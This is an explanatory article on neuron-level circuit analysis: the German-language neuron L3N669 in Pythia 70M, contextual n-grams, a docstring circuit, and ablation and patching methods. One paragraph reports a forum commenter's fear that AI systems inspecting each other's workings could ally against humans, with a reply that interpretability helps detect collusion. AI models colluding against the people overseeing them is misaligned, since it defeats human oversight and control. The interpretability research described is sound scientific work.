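# Lovis Heindrich, Stefan Heimersheim and neuron-level circuit analysis

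## What did Heindrich and Heimersheim publish about circuits, and with whom?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Many researchers in the field look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Lovis Heindrich and Stefan Heimersheim worked on separate circuit projects in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and Neel Nanda supervised both. Heindrich and Lucia Quirke studied a neuron that responds to German text in a small language model. Heimersheim and Jett Janiak studied how another small model completes the documentation of Python functions.

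Quirke, Heindrich, Wes Gurnee and Nanda published the German study, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, in November 2023. They found that parts of the model's late layers continue certain common German sequences only when the German neuron is active, and that the model's error on German text grows by more than 10% without that neuron. According to the statement of contributions, Heindrich and Quirke "led the project, implemented all experiments and wrote the paper". Nanda was the main supervisor, Gurnee co-supervised, and both gave feedback throughout. The two lead authors contributed equally and randomised the order of their names.

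SERI MATS, as the programme was then called, provided funding and mentorship through its Summer 2023 round. The MATS page for the paper by Quirke and colleagues lists Quirke and Heindrich as the fellows. The four presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, "Attributing Model Behavior at Scale". The workshop abstract uses the term "hierarchical feature" where the full paper uses "second-order circuit", which Quirke and colleagues define as a circuit assembled from parts that had already formed and worked separately.

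Searches of LessWrong, a forum where much interpretability work appears, found no post by Heindrich on this research, alone or with Heimersheim. The paper does not list Heimersheim as an author or cite any such post.

Heindrich took a master's degree in artificial intelligence at Utrecht and worked on software that teaches people planning strategies, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems profile *Lovis Heindrich*. Heimersheim has a Cambridge doctorate in astronomy and has since worked at the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI, according to FAR.AI's staff page *Stefan Heimersheim*. He was not a co-author of Heindrich's next interpretability paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which Heindrich wrote with Philip Torr, Fazl Barez and Veronika Thost. It tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination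 of a few learned features.

### Inside a transformer

Both projects concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the study from which the German project grew, gives the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. At each token the model holds a vector, a list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

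Two kinds of layer do the adding. An attention layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads, and each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and copies information from those with high weight. A feed-forward or MLP layer works on each position separately, and its units are the neurons. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee and colleagues write the effect of an MLP layer on the stream *h* as

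$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{fc}\big) + b_{proj}$$

Here γ normalises the vector, and the matrix *W*<sub>fc</sub> and constants *b*<sub>fc</sub> turn it into one number per neuron. The function σ squashes negative numbers to roughly zero, and its output is the neuron's activation, so a neuron activates noticeably only when its number is positive. Finally, *W*<sub>proj</sub> adds each neuron's fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation.

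After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy loss measures how good those probabilities are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss is 0.69 if the correct token had a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it had a probability of one tenth.

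A network would be easy to read neuron by neuron if every neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it activated for a single recognisable property of the text, or feature. Polysemantic neurons instead activate for several unrelated features. They must exist wherever a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a condition known as superposition. Superposition causes interference between features that share the same space.

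A small construction by Gurnee and colleagues makes the price visible. Take *n* features of which exactly one is present at a time, and give each an arrow of length α, with the arrows evenly spaced around a circle. All *n* features now fit into two dimensions. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the current vector with that feature's arrow, add a negative constant *b*, and turn any negative result into zero. This works perfectly if

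$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n}\right)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad b=-\alpha^2\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n}$$

For five features, α² is about 1.45 and *b* is about −0.45, and the output is 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the other four. If two features that are not neighbours on the circle occur together, the output is 0 for both and 0.45 for the absent feature between them. Superposition therefore works well for features that never occur together and badly for features that do. N-grams, sequences of *n* tokens, are the ideal case because only one sequence of a given length can end at a given token. "This text is in French" is a much worse candidate because it occurs together with many other features.

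### The docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied one of Nanda's open-source toy models during the Winter 2022 cohort of MATS. The model has attention layers but no MLP layers, so the circuit contains no neurons. Heimersheim and Janiak searched code for passages where this model did much better than a similar one with three layers. The clearest case was the docstring, the description that follows the first line of a Python function. In one common style, each line of the docstring starts with ":param" and an argument name, in the same order as in the function's definition. If the definition lists `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has covered the first two, the next name should be `files`. The model got this right about 75% of the time, even with random names.

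A model could get that answer by counting lines, by excluding names that have already appeared twice, or by taking the last name in the docstring, finding it in the definition and outputting the name after it. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to isolate the last method, so they added extra names to the definition, which made counting and exclusion fail. The model's accuracy dropped to 56%, where chance would give 17%.

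They then traced the information with activation patching, which means saving the activations from a run on one prompt, inserting some of them into a run on another, and seeing what changes. The prompts in each pair differed only in certain argument names. If inserting one head's output from the altered prompt reduced the correct name's margin over the highest-scoring wrong name, that head had been carrying information about the altered names.

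Here B is the last argument named in the docstring so far, and C, the next argument in the definition, is the right answer. In the definition, head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting from zero) copies the identity of B onto the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma onto C. At the final "param" in the docstring, head 1.4 also attends to the name that followed the previous "param", which is B, and copies its identity there. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match between these two copies of B's identity to attend to C and copy it into the output. The circuit has three levels of composition because heads 3.0 and 3.6 depend on head 2.0, which depends on head 1.4.

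They were surprised to find that head 1.4 performs two different functions in one prompt, so the problem of components with several functions affects attention heads as well as neurons. Janiak's list of LessWrong posts includes a follow-up about this head.

Heimersheim and Janiak estimate that the circuit explains no more than half of the model's performance. The gap looks smaller when measured by accuracy. With only eight heads intact and every other head's output replaced, the model still chose the right name 42% of the time. Keeping three more heads intact raised this to 58%, above the full model's accuracy, and removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. Some heads evidently work against the task, so the share of performance recovered is an unreliable measure of whether a circuit is complete.

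The direction of patching also matters, as one of the authors explained in the comments. If a result depends on two heads both being right, restoring one head in a corrupted run has no effect, but corrupting one head in a clean run shows that the head matters. If either head is enough, the reverse is true. The pair ran most experiments in both directions.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, which misidentifies the model as GPT-2 Small, questions whether the circuit binds variables to their places or does something simpler, such as copying by position. The added arguments are evidence against plain line-counting. But the mechanism Heimersheim and Janiak describe matches a name and copies what came next, which doesn't require the model to represent a variable as such.

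The post's acknowledgements show how close the two groups were, though the post is unrelated to German text. Heimersheim and Janiak thank Gurnee. Gurnee and colleagues thank them both, and Quirke and colleagues thank Janiak for reviewing their paper.

### Language neurons before the German study

Heindrich's work builds directly on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (May 2023), which Nanda describes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* as another product of his MATS mentoring. The paper uses sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a property of the text from the model's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to *k* neurons. When *k* is 1, a good score means that a single neuron's activation predicts the property well. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven models with between 70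 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

In early layers they mostly found superposition. For instance, many neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. By contrast, the team found single neurons that were active almost only in one language. They identified these by averaging each neuron's activation over each of about 28,000 passages from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. They called them context neurons and found others for programming languages and types of document.

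One function of a context neuron seems to be distinguishing different uses of the same token. For example, "die" is a verb in English and an article in German, and a model that has detected the language can treat the two differently. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model that activates on the keyword "return" only in Go code.

To test whether the model uses such neurons, they fixed one at zero and measured the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French passages rose by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, it rose by 0.2%. Because the effect is so much larger in the smallest model, a language neuron is easiest to study there, but the result is a doubtful guide to how much any one neuron matters in a large model.

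They also did not claim to have proved that the neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also activates on French names in other languages' text, and parliamentary speeches resemble each other in style and subject, so a probe could detect more than language. A rare second meaning is even harder to rule out. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one neuron in the smallest model fell on the "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". Those examples alone would suggest that the neuron detects one German word stem, but it is polysemantic and responds to a huge variety of other sequences.

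The fullest assessment posted under the LessWrong version of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is by the paper's supervisor, evidently Nanda, who admits to being "extremely biased". Nanda valued the paper as some of the first evidence of superposition in real language models and judged that its results had largely held up, but did not think it was groundbreaking. Nanda was helped most by the contrast between compound words, which share neurons easily, and "this text is in French", which has its own neuron.

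Another commenter feared that AI systems able to inspect each other's workings could form alliances against humans, and that interpretability would help them. The reply was that this fear rests on several strong assumptions, including that dangerous systems would need human research to do this, and that it ignores the use of interpretability to spot collusion. A third commenter proposed automating the case studies with language models, then later added that OpenAI had just released software for explaining single neurons and suggested extending it to features in superposition.

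Gurnee and colleagues suggested following such neurons through training, and the models they had used were built for that sort of question. The models came from *Pythia*, in which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one set on the Pile, a public and mainly English text collection, and a second on the same collection without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model was trained on the same data in the same order.

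For each model they also published 154 checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Researchers can run the same test on each copy to see when a neuron or an ability appears. After the first thousand steps, neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens of training apart, so a quick change can happen entirely between two of them. Heindrich and Quirke chose the smallest model, Pythia 70M, which has six layers of 2,048 neurons each. Gurnee and colleagues had used an early release of the suite that its makers later updated, and the German project ran its own search for language neurons.

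## How does the German neuron help the model predict text?

Quirke and colleagues found that the German neuron, L3N669, enables later layers to continue certain German sequences and also directly raises the scores of common German tokens. They based these findings on a probe, an ablation, two patching experiments and an analysis of the neuron's weights.

### Finding the neuron

A neuron that helps with German should at least carry information about whether the text is German. To find such neurons, Quirke and colleagues collected 10,000 activations of each neuron on German text and 10,000 on English text. For each neuron they trained a logistic probe on 16,000 of these activations, picked at random, and tested it on the other 4,000. The probe converts a single activation *a* into a probability:

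$$P(\text{German}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wa+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. If *w* is positive, the probability passes one half at *a* = −*b*/*w*, so the probe labels values of *a* above that threshold as German and values below it as English.

They graded the probes with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of "German" labels that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of German activations that get the label):

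$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Here *TP* counts German activations labelled German, *FP* English activations labelled German, and *FN* German activations labelled English. L3N669 scored 0.97, the highest of any neuron. If the test set held 2,000 activations per language and the errors were balanced, that score would mean 60 mislabelled activations in each language.

A high probe score shows that a neuron carries information about the language, but not that the model uses that information. At some point in training, 229 neurons scored 0.85 or more, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on predictions in either language. The probe also compares German only with English, so a neuron that responded equally to German and Dutch could get the same score.

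### Ablating the neuron

To test whether the model uses L3N669, Quirke and colleagues ran the model on German text while fixing the neuron at its average activation on English text. This intervention, a form of mean ablation, raised the loss by more than 10%, a large effect for one of the model's 12,288 neurons. If the normal loss were 2.0, for example, a 10% rise would add 0.2, which would multiply the geometric average of the correct tokens' probabilities by *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 0.82.

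Almost any damage to a network can raise its loss, so a control is important. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), mean ablation of the top 1% of units for each grammatical phenomenon reduced performance by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units reduced it by 5.82%. The German study has a partial control, since most of the other neurons with high F1 scores hardly affected the loss when ablated.

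Researchers have not agreed on the best value to replace an activation with, as Li and Janson note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (2024). The two simplest options are zero and the average. Any activation is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Quirke and colleagues chose the average because later components may rely on that constant part of the activation.

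The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more when the average activation is further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that the effects of the two methods correlate at 0.988 or more in five models with average activations near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their tests on groups of MLP neurons with both methods. The drops in accuracy correlated at 0.80 to 0.98, and their conclusions held. L3N669 is probably inactive on most English text, so its English average would be close to zero and the choice would matter little.

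The choice of reference text matters more. The neuron's signal is presumably fairly steady within German text, so fixing it at its *German* average would probably do little harm to the model's predictions. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. On purely German text, that constant would probably be close to the German average, and the test would show almost no effect even though the neuron matters a great deal. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. Quirke and colleagues state theirs, and their 10% measures how much worse the model predicts German when this neuron has its English value.

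Some of that 10% may come from noise that the ablation adds by pushing activations outside their usual range, rather than from the information it removes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) distinguish these two effects in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48–51% when they replaced the units' activations with zero, the average or the most common value, but to 18–27% when they used activations from randomly generated text.

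In the German experiment, the neuron is set to its usual value for English text while the rest of the residual stream still carries German, which is an unusual combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs examples in which an unnatural state activates pathways that the network does not normally use, yet the result still seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. This is difficult to rule out in practice because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

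### Separating direct and indirect effects

The neuron's output can affect the logits directly, by staying in the residual stream until the end, or indirectly, by changing the outputs of later attention and MLP layers. Quirke and colleagues separated the two effects with a form of activation patching from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). The method requires two runs on the same text for each measurement.

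For the direct effect:

1. Run the model normally and save the activations of all later components.
2. Run it again with the neuron ablated, and insert the saved activations into the later components. These now behave as if nothing had happened, so the output changes only because the neuron's own contribution has changed.

For the indirect effect:

1. Run the model with the neuron ablated and save the activations of all later components.
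2. Run it again with the neuron intact, and insert the saved activations. The neuron's own contribution is back, but the later components behave as if the neuron still had its English value.

Each effect is the rise in loss compared with a normal run. On German text in general, both were large.

The two effects need not add up to the total. For example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and let the margin be the correct token's logit minus the other's. The loss is then ln(1 + *e*<sup>−margin</sup>). Suppose also that the margin in the normal run is 3, of which the neuron contributes 1 directly and 2 through later layers.

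| Neuron | Later layers | Margin | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3 | 0.05 | – |
| Ablated | Normal | 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 (direct) |
| Normal | As after ablation | 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 (indirect) |
| Ablated | As after ablation | 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 (total) |

The margins add up (1 + 2 = 3), but the rises in loss don't. Removing each contribution separately raises the loss by 0.08 and 0.26, a total of 0.34, which is little more than half the 0.64 rise from removing both. The model still favours the right token when it loses either contribution, but does no better than chance without both.

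In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) proved the general rule that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, the total is simply the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In the example, the reverse change is to restore the later layers while the neuron stays ablated. This lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13, an indirect effect of −0.56, so the total effect is 0.08 − (−0.56) = 0.64. The later layers' contribution therefore lowers the loss by 0.26 when the direct contribution is in place and by 0.56 when it is not. McGrath and colleagues measured effects on logits, which add up apart from the final normalisation. Quirke and colleagues measured loss, so their direct and indirect figures show that both routes matter but cannot be read as shares of the 10%.

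Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later layers sometimes compensate for the damage. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the Hydra effect and a related change in the MLP layers together restored about 70% of the logit that an ablation had removed. However, they ablated whole attention layers, and a six-layer model may respond quite differently to losing one neuron.

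### The direct boost to German tokens

To see which tokens the neuron favours directly, Quirke and colleagues used direct logit attribution. For a token *v* it is

$$\text{DLA}(v)=w_{out}\cdot u_v$$

where *w*<sub>out</sub> is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and *u*<sub>v</sub> is the token's unembedding vector, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. A positive result means that the neuron raises the token's logit when it is active. The calculation uses only the model's weights, so it needs no text.

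They took the 200 most frequent tokens in each language, counting only tokens with at least one letter, and dropped those on both lists, which left 188 per language. On average, the neuron strongly boosts the logits of the German tokens and hardly changes those of the English ones. Because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, this has the same effect as lowering the English logits and leaving the German ones unchanged.

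The neuron adds the same vector wherever it is active, scaled by its activation. This can make common German words more likely in general, but it can't determine which one fits the sentence.

### Contextual n-grams

Other parts of the model predict the specific next word, and some of them depend on the German neuron. Quirke and colleagues call an n-gram contextual if the model continues it correctly only when the neuron is active, or much better when it is. In an invented example, the n-gram is "Damen und Herren" ("ladies and gentlemen"), with each word as one token. A unit in a later layer could receive +1 if the last two tokens are "Damen und", +1 if the German neuron is active, and a constant −1.5. With both signals, its input is 0.5, so it activates and raises the logit of "Herren", while with only one signal its input is −0.5 and its activation stays close to zero.

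To find real cases, they looked for places in the dataset where ablating the neuron greatly increased the loss through the indirect route. From these they kept trigrams where the total increase in loss was large, the loss was low with the neuron intact, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

In running text, the rest of the sentence might make a trigram predictable, so they also tested each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. Such a prompt is recognisably German but has no meaning that could help predict the last token. They used this test as a further filter, and the final dataset has 189 trigrams.

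In the trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on these trigrams, and the rise comes from the indirect effect. Both results are weaker than they sound, because Quirke and colleagues selected the trigrams for a large rise in loss and for an indirect effect that exceeds the direct one. Any set that passed these filters would show the same pattern. They say that they cherry-picked the cases and make no claim about n-grams in general. The selection could not guarantee, however, that such trigrams would exist, or that they would still depend on the neuron after a string of random words.

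The 189 trigrams do not account for all of the neuron's indirect effect on German text. Quirke and colleagues are confident that contextual n-grams are an important function of the neuron but unsure whether this is the only circuit it belongs to. In the abstract for their workshop poster, they call this function "one role of this neuron".

### What removing or restoring a component can prove

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat mean ablation as one kind of patching and explain what each kind can establish. Their main example is another trigram, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If a researcher replaces the output of the head, the output of the neuron or either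 word's embedding with activations from random words, the prediction fails, so all of them are necessary. If the researcher starts from random words and restores one component at a time, only the neuron's output restores the prediction.

The head can still matter, because the restored output comes from a run that already included the head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that components sufficient to restore a behaviour form a cross-section of the circuit. Heimersheim explained the term to a reader with two chains, A→B→C and D→E→F, which both feed the output. Restoring B and E is enough to recover the behaviour, but the other four components also belong to the circuit.

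The direct-effect run on the German trigrams is a restoration of this sort. L3N669 is ablated, the later layers get their normal activations back, and much of the extra loss disappears. This doesn't show that the model can do without the neuron, because the restored activations come from a run in which the neuron was working and so already include its effect on the later layers.

Ablation shows that the neuron's normal value is necessary for good predictions on these trigrams, but it doesn't show whether the neuron's signal is sufficient. One could test this directly by putting a trigram after English tokens, setting the neuron to its German average and checking whether the model now completes the sequence.

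Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching between two matched prompts over ablation, since a good pair changes one property and keeps the rest. For example, patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from an Italian version should locate where the model represents the language, because the fact stays the same. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used matched prompts on a large scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They replaced the activations of the neurons most important for one language task, such as subject-verb agreement, with those from a minimally different prompt that had a different correct answer. Accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4 percentage points on average, and on reasoning tasks by less than half a point.

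German trigrams are harder to match because the trigram itself is German, so no English prompt can keep it and change only the language. Changing the tokens before the trigram is probably the closest available substitute.

The loss measure is also ambiguous because it depends on the log-probability of the correct token, which rises if the model boosts that token or suppresses other tokens. The trigram results could reflect either mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the difference between two logits, but they advise checking each answer separately because that difference has the same ambiguity. They also stress that patching results apply only to the kind of prompts used, here parliamentary proceedings and strings of frequent German tokens.

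### Which later neurons continue the n-grams?

Quirke and colleagues attribute the contextual n-grams to late-layer neurons in their abstract, but write in their discussion of related work that these n-grams "are not aligned with the neuron basis". Both statements can be true if the late MLP layers process the n-grams and each n-gram corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. The single unit in the "Damen und Herren" illustration would then represent a group of neurons that probably take part in other n-grams too.

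The patching experiments replace all later components at once, including attention heads, so they cannot show which neurons contribute to any given trigram, or whether L3N669 affects those neurons directly or through other components. It is also unclear whether the German signal switches the n-gram response on or only strengthens it.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, a finer method that lets a change in one component reach only one chosen target. Patching the paths from L3N669 to individual late neurons, or to combinations of them, could show which ones depend on the German signal.

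## How did the German n-gram circuit form during training?

Quirke and colleagues repeated their tests on checkpoints from throughout Pythia 70M's training. The model learned to detect German and to continue German trigrams early, at about the same time. It came to depend on the German neuron to continue those trigrams only later.

### The order of events

The loss on almost all of the 189 trigrams fell sharply around checkpoint 10, then improved only marginally over the rest of training. The loss on ordinary German and English text dropped in the same period, and many neurons, including L3N669, began to separate the two languages. Quirke and colleagues call this a phase transition, a rapid change in what the model can do. L3N669 kept improving as a detector after this, and ablating it began to hurt performance even later.

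| Checkpoint | F1 score of L3N669 | Effect of ablating L3N669 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.90 | – |
| 20 | – | German loss rises by 0.4% |
| 30 | 0.97 | Negligible on the trigrams until about this point |
| 100 | – | German loss rises by over 10% |

The rise in loss on the trigrams eventually exceeded 100%, but the absolute change can be modest because their loss is already low. For example, if a trigram's loss doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, the probability of the correct token would fall from 61% to 37%.

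Quirke and colleagues give checkpoint numbers, not training steps. Pythia's checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so the difference between two checkpoint numbers doesn't measure the amount of training between them.

The early dates are also uncertain because they come from two kinds of measurement. The F1 score depends only on the neuron's activation, while the trigram loss also depends on the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits and is still changing early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Pythia-6.9B to tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. By step 512 the probes were almost always right, but the model's verb predictions were still at chance. Pythia 70M may likewise have encoded some German trigrams before this was measurable in its loss. This problem matters less for the later growth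 in the ablation effect, because the lag He and colleagues found between encoding and output was largest early in training.

Detecting a language can be a simple computation, which may be why the model learned it so soon. Quirke and colleagues think the German neuron formed partly by modelling how often single tokens occur in German. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows how a model can turn such frequencies into a neuron's activation. Six attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small spread their attention over many earlier tokens, and their combined input to neuron *j* is approximately

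$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

Here pos<sub>i</sub> is a weight for position *i*, and *c*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is a fixed contribution from the token at that position. For one neuron, "London", "favour" and "centre" push the sum in one direction and "Texas", "favor" and "center" in the other, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A German detector could add up evidence from common German tokens in the same way. However, Gibson studied the first layer of a different, fully trained model. L3N669 is in layer 3 and may use more elaborate inputs.

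### A circuit made from existing parts

This can be called a second-order circuit because both parts worked before the model connected them. Early in training, the model continued the trigrams about as well with L3N669 ablated as with it intact. By the end, it depended on the neuron, but its loss on the trigrams was hardly lower than before.

That is puzzling, because training adjusts weights to reduce the loss. If connecting the parts helped so little with the trigrams, it presumably helped elsewhere or was a side effect of other changes.

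Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found more stability when they traced circuits for four tasks through the checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual attention heads took on or lost roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The mechanism for the German trigrams, by contrast, acquired an extra condition without a change in behaviour. The findings are compatible. Tigges and colleagues examined different tasks and treated each MLP layer as one component, so they could easily have missed a new dependence on one neuron.

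### Did the dependence really grow gradually?

Quirke and colleagues selected trigrams for which the trained model relied heavily on the neuron. Choosing trigrams this way could exaggerate the growth. Even if each trigram's dependence on the neuron drifted randomly during training, with no overall trend, the trigrams with the highest final dependence would show an average rise, because the selection would favour those that had happened to drift upwards.

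The result on ordinary German text, where the effect of ablation grew more than 25-fold between checkpoints 20 and 100, doesn't depend on that selection. A milder version of the problem remains, because Quirke and colleagues focused on L3N669 because it had the largest effect. But they also mention a few other context neurons that survived the early period and gradually became important.

Even a real rise need not mean that later layers formed new connections to the neuron. If *a* is the neuron's activation on a German token and *ā*<sub>E</sub> its average on English text, the ablation changes the residual stream by

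$$\Delta h = (\bar a_{E} - a)\,w_{out}$$

The change Δ*h* gets larger if training increases the neuron's activation on German or lengthens its output vector *w*<sub>out</sub>. The F1 score can miss this increase, since multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten leaves the two languages just as easy to separate. Measuring the size of Δ*h* at each checkpoint would show how much of the growth could come from a stronger signal.

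Redundancy among the German neurons is unlikely to be the main reason that ablating L3N669 raised the loss so little early in training. When many neurons carry the same information, removing one does little harm, which could hide the model's dependence on that information. But most of the other German neurons had disappeared by checkpoint 15, and ablating L3N669 at checkpoint 20 still raised the loss by only 0.4%.

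All of this evidence comes from one training run. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty Pythia runs, found that training followed consistent trajectories across random seeds and model sizes, apart from a few outliers. The broad timing would therefore probably recur in another run, but we can't infer from this whether a single neuron would again become so important.

### The short-lived German neurons

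Most of the 229 neurons that reached an F1 score of 0.85 did so around checkpoint 10, and their scores dropped steeply by checkpoint 15. Quirke and colleagues could not explain why the model learned so many German detectors that it hardly used.

The evidence that the model hardly used these neurons early in training is fairly weak. Quirke and colleagues measured the ablation effects only at every tenth checkpoint, so they probably took just one measurement while a typical neuron in this group still detected German. They also ablated the neurons one at a time. Ablating all of them together at checkpoint 10 would be a much better test of whether the model relied on them as a group.

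Ranadive and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in image classifiers in 2023. Early in training, these networks form class-selective neurons, which respond to images of one class, and later unlearn them. Ablating such a neuron does the most damage early in training and less later. The German neurons, by contrast, represent a property of the input rather than one of the network's possible outputs, and ablating most of them never did much damage. A few also lasted and became more important.

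The short-lived neurons may be a by-product of how little the model represents early in training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) relates its measurements on Pythia-1.4B to earlier findings on effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's representations vary. Effective rank drops sharply early in pretraining and then recovers. If activations vary in only a few directions and one of these tracks the language, many neurons will separate German from English whether or not later layers use them. They would stop doing so as effective rank recovered. This explanation is speculative, but measuring the effective rank of Pythia 70M's layers at the same checkpoints could test it.

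### Could learning-rate warm-up explain the early jump?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In Pythia it rises linearly from zero to its maximum over the first 1,430 steps, a period called warm-up. If the length of each step is proportional to the learning rate, the total length of the first *t* steps of warm-up grows with *t*². A tenth of the way through warm-up, the model would have covered only a hundredth of the distance it covers by the end of warm-up. A model that would improve steadily at a constant learning rate could therefore seem to stall and then jump.

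Warm-up also affects which solutions training can reach. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), it mainly steers training towards regions where large learning rates are stable. Quirke and colleagues themselves acknowledged that they could not say whether they had seen a natural phase transition or a quirk of the optimiser.

Quirke later co-authored a more direct test, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), with Belrose, Pope and colleagues. They generated artificial text from simple n-gram models and measured Pythia's loss on it at each checkpoint. Loss reached its early low point first on text that matched only single-token frequencies, then on bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256. They then trained new versions of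 the 14M and 70M models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length. The longer warm-up did not consistently change the shape of the curves, and the random seed had very little effect.

He and colleagues instead halved the warm-up in a 31-million-parameter model. This did not change when the unembedding matrix developed, at least at the checkpoints they examined, but raising that matrix's own learning rate made it develop earlier.

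N-gram learning also follows a similar order in different networks. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the probabilities that models assigned to English words with n-gram statistics from their training data. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, the models' predictions correlated most closely with single-word frequencies at first, then with bigrams, then with longer sequences. This held for Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and for two non-transformer architectures.

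Theory also gives a reason to expect jumps. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* analyses a simplified two-layer transformer and shows that predictors based on shorter sequences lie near points where the gradient vanishes. Training can stay near one such point for a while and then move quickly to the next. These jumps arise from the loss itself rather than the learning-rate schedule, although the paper studies n-grams that a model infers from its prompt, which is a different task from memorising German phrases.

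Warm-up alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the staged learning of n-grams. It could still have affected the German result, because Belrose and colleagues did not look for German neurons, and a curve can shift earlier or later without changing shape. Running the German probe and the trigram test on their retrained 70M model would show whether the two abilities still appear together.

### The quantization model

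In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model of neural scaling, in which language models acquire many abilities suddenly. Under this model, an ability that seems to develop gradually is a sum of smaller abilities, each with its own sudden transition.

The slow growth of the German circuit doesn't fit this model easily, but it doesn't refute it, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that it does. If each trigram came to depend on the neuron in one step, but at a different time, the average over 189 trigrams would still rise smoothly. Separate curves for each trigram would help test this, though even a smooth curve for one trigram could combine several small steps as different late neurons formed connections to L3N669. The model is hard to test with loss curves alone because it can always explain a gradual change as a series of smaller sudden ones.

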